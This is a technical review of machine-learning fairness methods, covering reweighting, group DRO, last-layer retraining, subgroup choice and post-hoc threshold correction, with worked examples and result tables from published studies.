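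$$\lambda = (1-\gamma)\times\text{target share} + \gamma\times\text{training share}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1, and is larger when either group is small or when the same model suits both groups. If $\gamma$ is 0.5 in the hospital example, the best $\lambda$ is 0.2. With ten times as many patients, $\gamma$ falls to about 0.09 and the best $\lambda$ rises to 0.28. A model flexible enough to fit each group separately gains nothing from these weights, because the best prediction for a patient doesn't depend on the size of each group.

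Nobody knows the constants that determine $\gamma$ in practice, so the developer tries several values and keeps the one with the lowest weighted error on held-out data. Choosing $\gamma$ this way is hardest when shrinkage should matter most. In one experiment on Adult, Asiaee and Aryan trained on 500 people, of whom only 1% were women, for a population that was half women. Full weighting puts half the weight on five women, which leaves an effective sample size of about 20. Accuracy with full weighting was 81.3% and varied widely between runs. Shrinkage reached 82.3%, compared with 82.1% for unweighted training. Shrinkage had a larger advantage on COMPAS, where the training data were 10% Black and the test population 50%, scoring 66.8% compared with 65.2% for unweighted training.

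The method needs the target share, and it assumes that only the proportions of the groups differ between the training data and the population served. If patients within a group also differ between the two, for example because academic hospitals see sicker people, no choice of $\lambda$ corrects for that difference.

### When fairness looks free

Researchers usually measure the cost of a fairness constraint by comparing the constrained model with an ordinary one. Asiaee and Aryan point out that this comparison mixes three things. In words,

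$$\text{observed loss} = \text{fair model's shortfall} + \text{necessary loss} - \text{ordinary model's shortfall}.$$

A trained model's shortfall is how much less accurate it is than the best model of its kind for the target population. Suppose the necessary loss, the accuracy gap between the best predictor and the best fair predictor, is 2 percentage points. The trained fair model has a shortfall of 1 point, and the ordinary model has a shortfall of 4 points because its training data had the wrong mix of subgroups. The observed loss is 1 + 2 − 4 = −1 point, so fairness seems to raise accuracy. If better weights cut the ordinary model's shortfall to 1 point, the observed loss becomes 1 + 2 − 1 = 2 points.

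One experiment used 1,000 Adult records, 5% of them from women, and a test population that was half women. An ordinary model scored 74.8% and one with a penalty for violating demographic parity scored 76.2%, so the penalty seemed to help. But with shrinkage weights, the ordinary model scored 77.5%, 1.3 points higher than the penalized model.

The arithmetic of the decomposition is right, but these numbers are odd. In the paper's other experiment with 1,000 records, where only 1% came from women, the ordinary model scored 82.3%. The worse mismatch should have reduced its accuracy more. These three scores are also lower than the accuracy of predicting a low income for everyone. Kamiran and Calders's figures for the same dataset imply that about 11% of women and 30% of men have high incomes, so in a population that is half women, that prediction is right about 80% of the time.

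The rule that predicts a low income for everybody also casts doubt on Asiaee and Aryan's estimate of the accuracy lost to demographic parity. With 10% women in the training data, the shrinkage-weighted model scored 83.1% without the penalty and 78.5% with it, and they treat the 4.6-point difference as the true loss. But that rule satisfies demographic parity exactly and loses only about 3.5 points, so at least one point of the reported loss was avoidable.

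Even a well-weighted baseline doesn't isolate the accuracy that must be given up for fairness, because limited data still causes errors in both models. A fairness constraint can reduce these errors in the fair model by ruling out predictors that fit the sample by luck, so the fair model may beat the baseline for reasons unrelated to the mix of groups. Correcting the weights first is still sensible because it takes little work and removes one known source of error from the comparison.

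### When the records are wrong

So far we have assumed that the labels are correct. If the records are biased against a group, a fairness constraint can raise accuracy on unbiased data. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) proved this for a simplified population.

Suppose a lender has 600 older and 600 younger applicants. In each group, 300 have good payment records, of whom 200 would repay, and 300 have poor records, of whom 100 would repay. The most accurate rule approves only people with good records and is wrong a third of the time. Suppose also that two thirds of the younger repayers are missing from the training data, perhaps because they had other options and never took a loan from this lender. Among younger people with good records, the data then contain about 67 who repaid and 100 who defaulted.

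| Rule | Mistakes in the recorded data | Mistakes among all 1,200 applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Approve good records, older group only | 300 | 500 |
| Approve good records in both groups | 333 | 400 |
| Refuse everyone | 400 | 600 |

A learner that minimises recorded mistakes picks the first rule, which refuses every younger applicant. Equal opportunity excludes this rule because its true positive rate is 67% for the older group and zero for the younger one. The second rule passes even on the biased data, because repayers went missing at random and two thirds of the younger ones who remain still have good records. The third rule also passes, but it makes too many mistakes about older applicants. The constrained learner therefore picks the second rule, and true accuracy rises from 58% to 67%. Blum and Stangl's theorem implies that the constraint works here as long as younger people are less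 than three quarters of all applicants. Beyond that, refusing everyone makes the fewest recorded mistakes.

They also considered biased labels, where some younger repayers appear in the data as defaulters, and compared several remedies.

| Remedy | Missing repayers | Repayers labelled as defaulters | Both, possibly with missing defaulters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Works | Works | Works |
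| Equalized odds | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Reweighting to equal base rates | Works | Works | Fails |
| Demographic parity | Fails | Fails | Fails |

"Works" means that the remedy finds the best rule when there is enough data. For the constraints, this also requires conditions on noise and group size like the one above.

Equalized odds fails with biased labels because repayers mislabelled as defaulters inflate the false positive rate. If half of the younger repayers in the example were mislabelled, the best rule would appear to approve 200 of 450 younger defaulters (44%) but only 100 of 300 older ones (33%), so it would violate the constraint.

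Reweighting fails when two errors in the data cancel out in the base rate. Suppose 200 of 800 younger applicants would repay, and the features identify them perfectly. If half of them are wrongly labeled as defaulters and two thirds of the true defaulters are missing, the data contain 100 labeled repayers and 300 labeled defaulters. The base rate is still 25%, the same as in the older group, so the weights change nothing. But the people who would repay now have an even mix of labels, so a model gains no accuracy on these data by approving them.

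These results rest on strong assumptions. Blum and Stangl assume that the groups have equal true base rates, that the best rule errs at random and equally often in both groups, and that data are unlimited. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2023) relaxes some of these assumptions by letting the best rule's error rate vary from person to person up to a limit. It also extends the result to any population in which the best rule in the hypothesis class already satisfies equal opportunity and meets a robustness condition.

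The bias must also affect repayers at random. If 100 younger repayers went missing and all of them had good records, the best rule's recorded true positive rate for the younger group would be 50% instead of 67%, and the equal opportunity constraint would rule it out. Prejudice mostly against strong applicants, or mostly against borderline ones, has this kind of effect.

The hardest assumption to check is that the records are biased at all. Suppose nobody is missing in the first example, and younger people with good records really do repay only 67 times in 167. Then the recorded mistakes are the true ones, and the same constraint on the same data lowers accuracy by 3 points instead of raising it by 8. As with Hardt and colleagues' pair of scenarios, the lender can't tell from the dataset which case is true. That would take outside evidence, such as the repayment history of younger people who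 borrowed elsewhere.

In *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias*, Sharma, Deshpande and Ratn (2023) added bias to the training portions of Adult, COMPAS and two financial datasets by removing or relabelling members of the disadvantaged group, in 110 different combinations. They left the test data unchanged. Many standard fair classifiers became much less accurate and less fair as the bias grew, but reweighing and the reduction by Agarwal and colleagues stayed stable. Ordinary logistic regression trained on the unaltered data was often both more accurate and fairer than fair classifiers trained on the biased data. This design treats the test labels as the truth, so it can't detect bias already in the original records.

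## Can a trained network be rebalanced without training all of it again?

Weighting the training examples affects a simple model because the model can't get every example right, and the weights determine which mistakes it makes. Large neural networks often make no mistakes on the training data, so weighting can end up changing almost nothing.

### Why the weights fade

Suppose a lender uses one feature, which is +1 for every repayer and −1 for every defaulter. A logistic model gives an applicant with value $x$ the score $ax + b$ and approves scores above zero. The slope $a$ measures how confident the model is. The lender gives repayers ten times the weight of defaulters, which should push the model towards approving more people. The table shows the cutoff with the lowest weighted loss at each slope.

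| Slope | Best cutoff, equal weights | Best cutoff, repayers weighted 10 times |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1.65 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.67 |
| 5 | 0 | −0.23 |
| 50 | 0 | −0.02 |

At a slope of 1, the weights affect decisions so much that the model approves everyone, including defaulters. But once the model classifies every case correctly, becoming more confident always lowers its loss, so training keeps raising the slope and the cutoff moves back to zero, the midpoint between the two groups. When a straight boundary can separate the data, training ends up at the boundary with the widest margin, which depends on the positions of the nearest cases and not on their weights.

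Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether real networks behave this way. They trained networks on 5,000 cat and 5,000 dog pictures, with class weights from 256:1 to 1:256. Early on, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, most of the weights made no visible difference. All the networks trained without regularization (techniques that limit how closely a model fits its data) had test accuracy between 80% and 85%. The language model BERT behaved the same way on a paraphrase task, but the effect of the weights took over 100 passes to settle, and developers usually stop after three or four.

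Deleting images from one class changed the predictions, and importance weights did not undo the change. An L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters and so limits the slope, preserved some of the weights' effect. Byrd and Lipton found this unsatisfying because the strength of the correction then depends on a setting unrelated to the groups. In *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), the penalty was even less dependable, restoring some of the effect in a two-class image test but none when the weights were meant to correct class imbalance.

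Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, gave a formal account, in terms of margins, of how the effect of weights fades as training continues. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, explained why weights help before then. They trained a small network on 100 images each of two handwritten digits and 10 each of two others. Without weights, it could tell the common digits apart by step 40 but not the rare ones until step 183. With weights, it improved on all four together, by about step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, the weights make the network learn each distinction at the same speed but don't change the end point.

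### Minimising the worst group's loss

Subgroup weights are normally fixed before training. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, instead adjusted them during training, raising the weight of whichever subgroup currently had the highest loss. This method is called group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO).

Waterbirds is an image test made by pasting photographs of birds onto land or water backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land, so a network can learn to classify the bird by its background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A second test uses CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, to predict whether a person has blond hair. Only 1,387 of its 162,770 training images show blond men.

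A subgroup here is a combination of outcome and attribute, such as blond men. Accuracy within a subgroup is therefore either a true positive rate or one minus a false positive rate. If the lowest of these accuracies is 90%, neither rate can differ between men and women by more than 10 percentage points, so high worst-group accuracy implies approximate equalized odds.

A network trained the usual way was right on almost every training image in every subgroup. On test images its average accuracy was 97.3% on Waterbirds and 94.8% on CelebA, but its worst-group accuracy was only 60.0% and 41.1%. Group DRO alone raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 76.9%, with an average of 97.4%. It didn't help on CelebA, where the average was 94.7% and worst-group accuracy stayed at 41.1%, because every subgroup's training loss was already close to zero and there was little left to minimise.

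Sagawa and colleagues then raised the L2 penalty to at least 1,000 times its default, so that the network could no longer fit all the training data. Group DRO reached 96.6% average accuracy and 84.6% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, and 93.5% and 86.7% on CelebA. Ordinary training with the same penalty did worse on the worst group than before, reaching 95.7% and 21.3% on Waterbirds and 95.8% and 37.8% on CelebA. When a network cannot fit every example, minimising only the average loss leads to errors on the small subgroups.

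Overfitting is also worse for small subgroups. In the Waterbirds network with group DRO and the strong penalty, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images for the smallest subgroup and 1.0 point lower for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added a term proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ to each subgroup's loss, where $n$ is the subgroup's size. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

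### Throwing data away

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, asked whether such methods beat balancing the data. They compared seven methods on four datasets, trying 50 random combinations of settings for each method and running each combination five times. Cutting every subgroup down to the size of the smallest gave worst-group accuracy of 89.1% on Waterbirds and 85.6% on CelebA, compared with 87.1% and 86.9% for group DRO. On Waterbirds, the cut left 224 of the 4,795 training images. Their main comparison reports no average accuracies, so it doesn't show how much balancing lowered them.

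Ordinary training scored 85.5% on the worst Waterbirds group in this study, compared with 63.7% in Sagawa and colleagues' best-tuned version, probably because the two studies searched over settings differently. A method's apparent advantage therefore depends heavily on how well the baseline was tuned.

The separable example shows why deletion does not need strong regularization. Deletion can remove the cases nearest the boundary and so move it, while reweighting keeps those cases. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only weak regularization, worst-group accuracy fell by an average of 1.5 points with subgroup deletion, 12 with more frequent sampling of small subgroups, and 10.3 with group DRO.

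Balancing fell well short of Group DRO on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs where the task is to say whether the second sentence contradicts the first, follows from it, or does neither. The best balancing method reached 69.6% accuracy on the worst group, while Group DRO reached 78.0%. Words such as "never" hint at a contradiction, but Idrissi and colleagues suspect that this shortcut helps with too little of the data to justify the information that balancing loses.

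### Refitting only the last layer

A neural network converts an image into a list of numbers, called learned features, and its last layer takes a weighted sum of these to produce a score. If the features already describe both the bird and the background, only the last layer needs to change.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, showed that a network that relies on a spurious correlation has often still learned the features it needs. They trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in every image. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on test images with ordinary backgrounds, but 94% on images of the same birds against plain grey. The network had learned to recognise the birds but relied too much on the background.

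The original version of last-layer retraining freezes every layer except the last. It cuts each subgroup in the held-out data down to the size of the smallest, then fits a new last layer by logistic regression, with a penalty that drops unhelpful features. It does this for ten random balanced subsets and averages the resulting layers, which recovers some of the information that a single subset discards. Refitting on images that the network had already trained on worked much less well than refitting on held-out data.

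| Method | Waterbirds: average / worst | CelebA: average / worst | MultiNLI: average / worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (Sagawa and colleagues) | 97.0% / 63.7% | 94.9% / 47.8% | 82.8% / 66.4% |
| Upweighting small subgroups (Sagawa and colleagues) | 95.1% / 88.0% | 92.9% / 83.3% | 81.2% / 64.8% |
| Group DRO (Sagawa and colleagues) | 93.5% / 91.4% | 92.9% / 88.9% | 81.4% / 77.7% |
| Ordinary training (Kirichenko and colleagues) | 98.1% / 74.9% | 95.3% / 46.9% | 82.8% / 65.9% |
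| Last-layer retraining (Kirichenko and colleagues) | 94.2% / 92.9% | 91.3% / 88.3% | 82.1% / 74.7% |

On CelebA, retraining the last layer lowered average accuracy by 4 points and raised worst-group accuracy by 41 points. These averages weight each subgroup by its share of the training data, so they represent accuracy in use only if the shortcut is as reliable then as it was in training. If blond men were as common as the other subgroups, the corrected network would probably have higher average accuracy too.

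The result also matters for Woodworth and colleagues' counterexample, where the classifier's answers contain no information about the payment record. A developer who has the network itself may find the record among its features and refit the last layer to use it. This can fail if the shortcut predicts the label perfectly in the training data and is far easier to learn than the real signal. In one of Kirichenko and colleagues' tests, a simple digit above each picture always indicated whether the picture showed a car or a truck, and they could not recover the car-or-truck information well from the network's features.

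Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied last-layer retraining to medical data and found that it could raise worst-group accuracy but was still susceptible to shortcuts.

### Weights work again in the last layer

The last layer has far fewer parameters than the whole network, so it often can't fit all the held-out cases, and then weights keep their effect. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, worked out the best weight for two classes with bell-shaped distributions and squared loss. Let $\pi$ be the rare class's share, $r = (1-\pi)/\pi$ the ratio of the class sizes, and $\delta$ the number of features divided by the number of cases. The weight that equalises the two error rates is

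$$\rho = r + (r-1)\,\frac{\delta}{2\pi - \delta}.$$

Setting the rare class's weight to $r$, the ratio of common to rare cases, is the usual advice, but it is right only when there are many more cases than features. If the rare class makes up 20% of cases and there is one feature for every five cases, $r$ is 4 but the best weight is 7. With the same class balance and more than two features for every five cases, no weight equalises the errors.

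Suppose the centres of the two classes are four standard deviations apart. Stromberg and colleagues' formulas then give these error rates.

| Method | Rare class | Common class | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 9.4% | 1.7% | 3.2% |
| Weight of 7 on the rare class | 5.5% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Deleting common cases until balanced | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% |

Deletion equalises the errors mostly by raising the common class's error, so for a last layer with limited data, I would try weights first. Idrissi and colleagues advise trying deletion first, but they were training whole networks, which can fit every case regardless of the weights.

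### Adding a fairness penalty

Balancing the subgroups doesn't guarantee equalized odds, so a developer can also add a penalty for the gap in error rates. *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks* (Mao, Deng and colleagues, 2023) compares applying this penalty to the whole network with applying it only to a new last layer. The table shows the equalized odds gap for predicting hair colour in CelebA, with gender as the protected attribute, averaged over 20 runs.

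| Method | Test accuracy | Gap in training | Gap in test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network, with penalty | 91.4% | 0.000 | 0.499 |
| New last layer, unbalanced data | 91.3% | 0.308 | 0.327 |
| New last layer, balanced data | 90.8% | 0.100 | 0.207 |
| New last layer, balanced data and penalty | 89.2% | 0.031 | 0.107 |

The whole network satisfied equalized odds perfectly on the training images but was far from satisfying it on new ones, as Woodworth and colleagues' theory predicts for a flexible model. The last layer has much less freedom to overfit. Combining balanced data with the penalty cut the test gap by almost four fifths and lowered accuracy by 2.2 points. With a different penalty, aimed at the worst subgroup, worst-group accuracy rose from 39.3% for the whole network to 80.3% for the last layer, while average accuracy fell from 91.0% to 89.8%.

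### Was there a free lunch?

In 2023 LaBonte and colleagues reported that refitting the last layer raised worst-group accuracy even when the held-out data was as unbalanced as the training data. They called this a "free lunch". *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, a 2025 paper that LaBonte co-wrote, mostly withdraws that claim.

The researchers kept the amount of data constant and varied the size of the minority subgroups from 5% to 100% of the majority's, separately for the first stage of training and for the refit. Refitting brought significant gains only when the held-out data was better balanced than the training data. When the balance was the same, worst-group accuracy didn't improve, and when it was worse, accuracy fell. The researchers traced the earlier gains on CelebA and on CivilComments, a dataset of toxic online comments, to a poor method of balancing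 classes in the first stage, which left the network room to improve. They traced the gains on Waterbirds to the held-out images, which came from a validation set that was already better balanced.

The main finding of Kirichenko and colleagues still holds, because their held-out data was fully balanced. The 2025 paper also found that refitting can repair a network whose first stage went badly. On CelebA, giving the rarer class more weight during full training led to very poor worst-group accuracy, but a class-balanced refit raised it to the level of the best fully trained network. Equal subgroup sizes aren't always ideal, though, since worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI fell as the subgroups approached equal size.

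### Which subgroups should a developer rebalance?

All these methods need someone to define the subgroups, and the groups between which the developer has found a gap aren't always the right ones. One chest X-ray model performed better for one sex than for the other, and balancing the data by sex didn't help. The model was treating chest drains and ECG wires as signs of disease, and these were more common in one sex than in the other.

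Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, recreated this problem in four datasets: handwritten digits, chest X-rays, CelebA and CivilComments. Each dataset had an outcome, a shortcut and a second attribute, which in the X-rays were fluid around the lungs, a pacemaker and the patient's sex. The shortcut agreed with the outcome in 95% of training cases for one sex and 80% for the other, and in half of all test cases. They trained 306 models, using four correction methods and up to 15 ways of dividing the data.

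The table averages the reported results over the four datasets and two methods, resampling and group DRO. The two groups defined by the second attribute each make up half the test set, so average accuracy is midway between their accuracies.

| Subgroups used for rebalancing | Average accuracy | Worse-off half | Gap between halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.7% | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| Second attribute | 73.0% | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
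| Second attribute and outcome | 73.6% | 69.9% | 7.4 points |
| Shortcut and outcome | 79.5% | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| All three | 80.2% | 79.2% | 2.0 points |

Rebalancing by the attribute that showed the gap did not narrow it, but rebalancing by the shortcut and the outcome halved it. The small losses in the second and third rows are within the variation between runs. Across all four methods, grouping by the second attribute alone lowered overall performance in 10 of 16 experiments. Correcting with random subgroups also generally gave worse results than no correction.

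Rebalancing helps only if it brings the training data closer to the population where the model will be used. Suppose there are 400 patients of each sex, half of them ill, and that having a pacemaker correctly predicts illness for 380 patients of one sex and 320 of the other. Sex and illness are already balanced, so balancing them changes nothing, and the pacemaker still predicts illness correctly for 700 of the 800 patients. Balancing pacemaker and illness gives the 100 exceptions as much total weight as the other 700, so the pacemaker's predictions are now correct for exactly half of the patients by weight. But they are still correct for 73% of one sex and 36% of the other. Balancing sex, pacemaker and illness together removes this difference, and it did best in the experiments.

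Alloula and colleagues measured how close each grouping could bring the training data to the test data. The distance was 0.527 without correction, and grouping by the second attribute left it unchanged. Grouping by shortcut and outcome reduced it to 0.113, and grouping by all three reduced it to zero. The distance correlated strongly with test performance, with coefficients between 0.73 and 0.97 in absolute value.

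This calculation requires knowing the shortcut and the population the model will serve, and Alloula and colleagues knew both because they built them in. They also studied only shortcuts, so their results may not apply where a model does badly on a group because the group has too few cases or wrong outcome labels. As with Schrouff and colleagues' coloured digits, a developer has to find out what causes the errors before choosing what to balance. If several causes are plausible, splitting the data more finely seems fairly safe, since dividing subgroups further made no significant difference in these tests. It is riskier for methods that delete data, because the smallest subgroup determines how much data is left.

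### When labels are missing or wrong

Last-layer retraining needs far fewer subgroup labels than group DRO, which uses them for the whole training set. Even methods described as needing no subgroup labels usually use some to choose their settings. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. They concluded that subgroup labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it.

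If the training data has no subgroup labels, a developer can try to guess which examples belong to the rare subgroups. A method called Just Train Twice trains a network briefly, assumes that the network's mistakes are cases where the shortcut fails, and gives those cases more weight in a second round of training. Kirichenko and colleagues list its published accuracy on CelebA as 88.0% on average and 81.1% for the worst group. When Idrissi and colleagues gave each method the same tuning effort, Just Train Twice reached 75.6% on the worst group, below the 79.7% they got from ordinary training.

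Balancing only the outcomes is simpler and needs no subgroup labels. Blond men make up 0.9% of the CelebA training images. Giving blond and dark-haired people equal weight raises that share to 2.9%, far below the 25% that balanced subgroups would give. Across Idrissi and colleagues' four datasets, sampling the rarer outcome more often raised average worst-group accuracy from 73.5% to 76.2%. Sampling by subgroup raised it to 78.4%. Deleting cases to balance the outcomes lowered it to 69.6%, perhaps because this removed many of the few cases in the rarest subgroups.

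Subgroup labels can also be wrong. Alloula and colleagues deliberately corrupted between 1% and 50% of them. Resampling and group DRO performed worse once more than 10% of the labels were wrong, but even at 50% they beat no correction. Methods that build the subgroups into the network's design were less reliable and often did worse than no correction at every noise level.

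## How large is the accuracy cost in measured comparisons?

How good a fairness method looks depends on what researchers compare it with, as the two very different scores for ordinary training on Waterbirds showed. Hundreds of papers have reported improvements over Hardt and colleagues' correction, but Cruz and Hardt argue that two errors confound such comparisons. The first is comparing methods that leave different gaps in error rates between groups. Researchers usually apply the correction so that error rates match exactly, while methods that change the data or the training leave some gap and so lose less accuracy. The second is building the methods on different underlying models, so that readers mistake a better model for a better fairness method.

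### Undoing the constraint

Cruz and Hardt's remedy is a step they call unprocessing. In a hypothetical example, a developer trains a lending model with a fairness constraint and tests it on 100 older and 100 younger borrowers, counting every mistake equally.

| Group | Score | Repaid | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 0.9 | 36 | 4 |
| Older | 0.6 | 18 | 12 |
| Older | 0.2 | 6 | 24 |
| Younger | 0.9 | 18 | 2 |
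| Younger | 0.4 | 16 | 24 |
| Younger | 0.15 | 6 | 34 |

The constrained model approves older borrowers who score at least 0.6 and younger ones who score at least 0.4. Its true positive rate is 90% for older borrowers and 85% for younger ones, and its false positive rates are 40% and 43%, so the largest gap between the groups is 5 points. Its accuracy is 73%. The developer compares it with an ordinary model corrected to exact equalized odds, which has an accuracy of 69%, and reports a gain of 4 points.

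To unprocess the constrained model, the developer keeps its scores and picks the thresholds that give the highest accuracy, ignoring fairness. Here that means a threshold of 0.5 for everyone, so the lender refuses the 40 younger borrowers who score 0.4. Accuracy rises to 77%, and the gap in true positive rates widens to 45 points. If the ordinary model was 75% accurate before its correction, the new model had better scores.

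Correcting the new model's own scores to exact equalized odds gives 70.8% accuracy. So about 1.8 of the 4 points came from better scores, and the other 2.2 came from allowing only the new model a 5-point gap. None came from the constraint itself, and the best thresholds on the same scores with the same gap also give 73%.

Adjusting the thresholds on a model's scores while allowing the gap it already has cannot reduce its accuracy, at least on the data used to fit the thresholds, because the model's current decisions are among the options. Whether correcting one model is enough was an open question, since the model that is most accurate without a constraint might be less accurate than others once the developer requires a small gap.

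### Eleven thousand models

Cruz and Hardt tested this on 11 scenarios. Ten use five tasks from the American Community Survey, a US census survey, with 0.6 to 2.3 million records per task. The tasks are to predict income, employment, commuting time, health insurance coverage and changes of address. The protected attribute is race, and they ran each task once with four racial groups and once with only White and Black people. The eleventh scenario uses MEPS, a US survey of medical care with 49,075 records, to predict who will use ten or more medical services in a year.

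They trained four ordinary learners (boosted trees, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression) and combined them with five fairness methods. Two of these methods rewrite the features, two are versions of Agarwal and colleagues' reduction, and one builds the constraint into boosted trees. Not every combination is possible, so there were 20 pairings, including the four learners on their own. Training each pairing with 50 random settings gave 1,000 models per scenario.

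Cruz and Hardt then unprocessed all 1,000 models on a validation set and took the most accurate one. They used a linear programme with a tolerance, as Xian and Zhao did, to correct that model to a series of gaps, from its original gap down to zero in steps of 0.01. Solving the programme usually takes a few seconds, whereas the iterative version of the reduction took about ten times as long to train as ordinary boosted trees.

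In all 11 scenarios, the single corrected model matched or beat every other model on new data at every gap, within 95% confidence intervals.

The winning model sometimes came from a fairness method. With four racial groups, plain boosted trees won on income and insurance, but the winner on commuting time and employment used features that a fairness method had rewritten, and the winner on changes of address came from the reduction. Some fairness methods produced slightly better scores than ordinary training, and Cruz and Hardt suggest that the extra computing they use may be one reason. Even in these cases, applying group thresholds to the scores was enough to reach any gap.

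Woodworth and colleagues' counterexamples didn't appear in these comparisons, probably because the scores were already close to Bayes optimal. Cruz and Hardt credit those scores to methods such as boosted trees, which do well on tabular data. Xian and Zhao also take the result as a sign that off-the-shelf learners are good enough starting points for correction.

The result ranks methods, so it can't show how far all of them fall short of the best fair predictor. The remaining accuracy loss is the minimum necessary only if the scores are close to Bayes optimal. The five fairness methods tested are also a small sample of the 335 in the survey mentioned earlier that change the data or the training. Cruz and Hardt note that few such methods have ready-to-use code. The thresholds depend on each person's race at decision time, which many organisations can't use. On MEPS, the smallest dataset, the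 confidence intervals were wide, and Cruz and Hardt say that scores on smaller datasets may be further from optimal.

The choice of data matters too. The most accurate income model had a gap of 0.38 with four racial groups but 0.16 with two. In four of the five two-group tasks the gap was below 0.1 before any correction, and in two it was below 0.01, which leaves almost no disparity to correct. Cruz and Hardt left out two popular benchmarks, COMPAS and German Credit. COMPAS has measurement bias and label leakage (the inputs reveal part of the answer). German Credit has only 1,000 records, from 1973 to 1975, and its coding makes it impossible to recover each person's sex.

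Later work supports parts of the finding. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) compared corrections on synthetic tabular data generated under differential privacy, which limits what the data can reveal about any one person. Changing the outputs reduced disparities more than changing the data or the training, although one of the three output methods gave erratic results. That ranking covers only disparity, so it doesn't show at which stage a correction loses the least accuracy. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* tested training with a fairness constraint and then correcting the outputs. On two tabular datasets, the combination often did no better than one method alone.

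### Images and text

Cruz and Hardt left images and text for future work. Mao and colleagues found with hair colour in CelebA that a large network can satisfy equalized odds on its training images and still be far from satisfying it on new ones.

*OxonFair* (Delaney, Fu and colleagues, 2024) shows that the same can happen with a simple decision tree. On Adult, a tree trained with the reduction had no gap in true positive rates on its training data, but a gap of 8.8 points on new data. Group thresholds chosen on held-out data left a gap of 1.1 points, and both versions were 81% accurate.

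For images, their toolkit trains a network with two final layers, one predicting the outcome and the other the group. The developer chooses group thresholds on held-out images, which amounts to subtracting a multiple of the group prediction from the outcome score. Both layers take weighted sums of the same learned features, so the developer can merge them into one. The finished network needs no group label but, like FRAPPÉ, uses the features.

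The table shows results on CelebA for two sets of attributes, with sex as the protected attribute. Each cell gives the accuracy and the gap in true positive rates.

| Method | Attributes that depend on gender | Inconsistently labelled attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 86.7%, 26.4 points | 83.0%, 21.9 points |
| Penalising features that reveal sex | 86.1%, 25.0 points | 82.5%, 29.1 points |
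| Separate classifiers for each sex on shared features | 85.6%, 6.5 points | 82.3%, 17.2 points |
| Merged group thresholds | 85.8%, 3.9 points | 82.1%, 2.4 points |

Closing most of the gap reduced accuracy by 0.9 points in both cases. The loss depends on the requirement, though. Delaney and colleagues also required a model to find at least 90% of the actual positives in each sex. An ordinarily trained model with one threshold for everyone, lowered far enough to meet this requirement, was 77.6% accurate. Using a separate threshold for each sex raised accuracy to 81.8%, because it avoided lowering the threshold for both sexes to help one.

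Disparities were harder to correct in text. On Twitter posts labelled for hate speech, an ordinary BERT model had 89.8% accuracy and a gap of 21.4 points between men and women. Thresholds chosen for accuracy, with the gap on validation data required to be under 5 points, gave 88.5% accuracy but still left a gap of 8.5 points. Delaney and colleagues attribute most of the difficulty to the small number of positive examples, since using people's true groups instead of predicted ones brought no reliable improvement. Resampling the smaller group barely narrowed the gap on Twitter, and on Jigsaw, a dataset of toxic comments, it widened the gap between religions from 7.3 points to 9.7.

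On Jigsaw, accuracy rose from 75.0% to 89.2% after a correction that cut the gap to 2.4 points, but most of that gain came from choosing the new thresholds for a different goal. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on positives and on negatives, fell from 74.8% to 60.5%.

### Training features that are cheaper to correct

In *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Sakata and Fukuchi, 2026), retraining also helped a correction most on images. They wanted to let developers change the permitted gap after training, as group thresholds do, without losing more accuracy than a model trained for that gap would.

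When the developer relaxes a strict demographic parity rule, some decisions switch back to what the most accurate rule would choose. Each switch recovers accuracy in proportion to the person's distance from the ordinary threshold, as in Menon and Williamson's cost formula. People whose scores are closest to the group thresholds required by strict parity switch first, so accuracy recovers fastest when many people have scores there. Sakata and Fukuchi train a transformation of the features that moves scores towards those thresholds, while a second term in the loss keeps the predictions accurate. The developer then applies group thresholds as usual.

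They compared ten settings of the permitted gap by hypervolume, which measures how much area a method's results cover on a chart of accuracy against disparity. A higher hypervolume is better, and the figures are averages over five runs.

| Dataset | Thresholds on ordinary scores | Thresholds on the new features | Best method retrained for each setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (faces) | 0.726 | 0.820 | 0.773 |
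| UTKFace (faces) | 0.820 | 0.858 | 0.888 |
| Adult | 0.785 | 0.801 | 0.755 |
| COMPAS | 0.760 | 0.816 | 0.841 |

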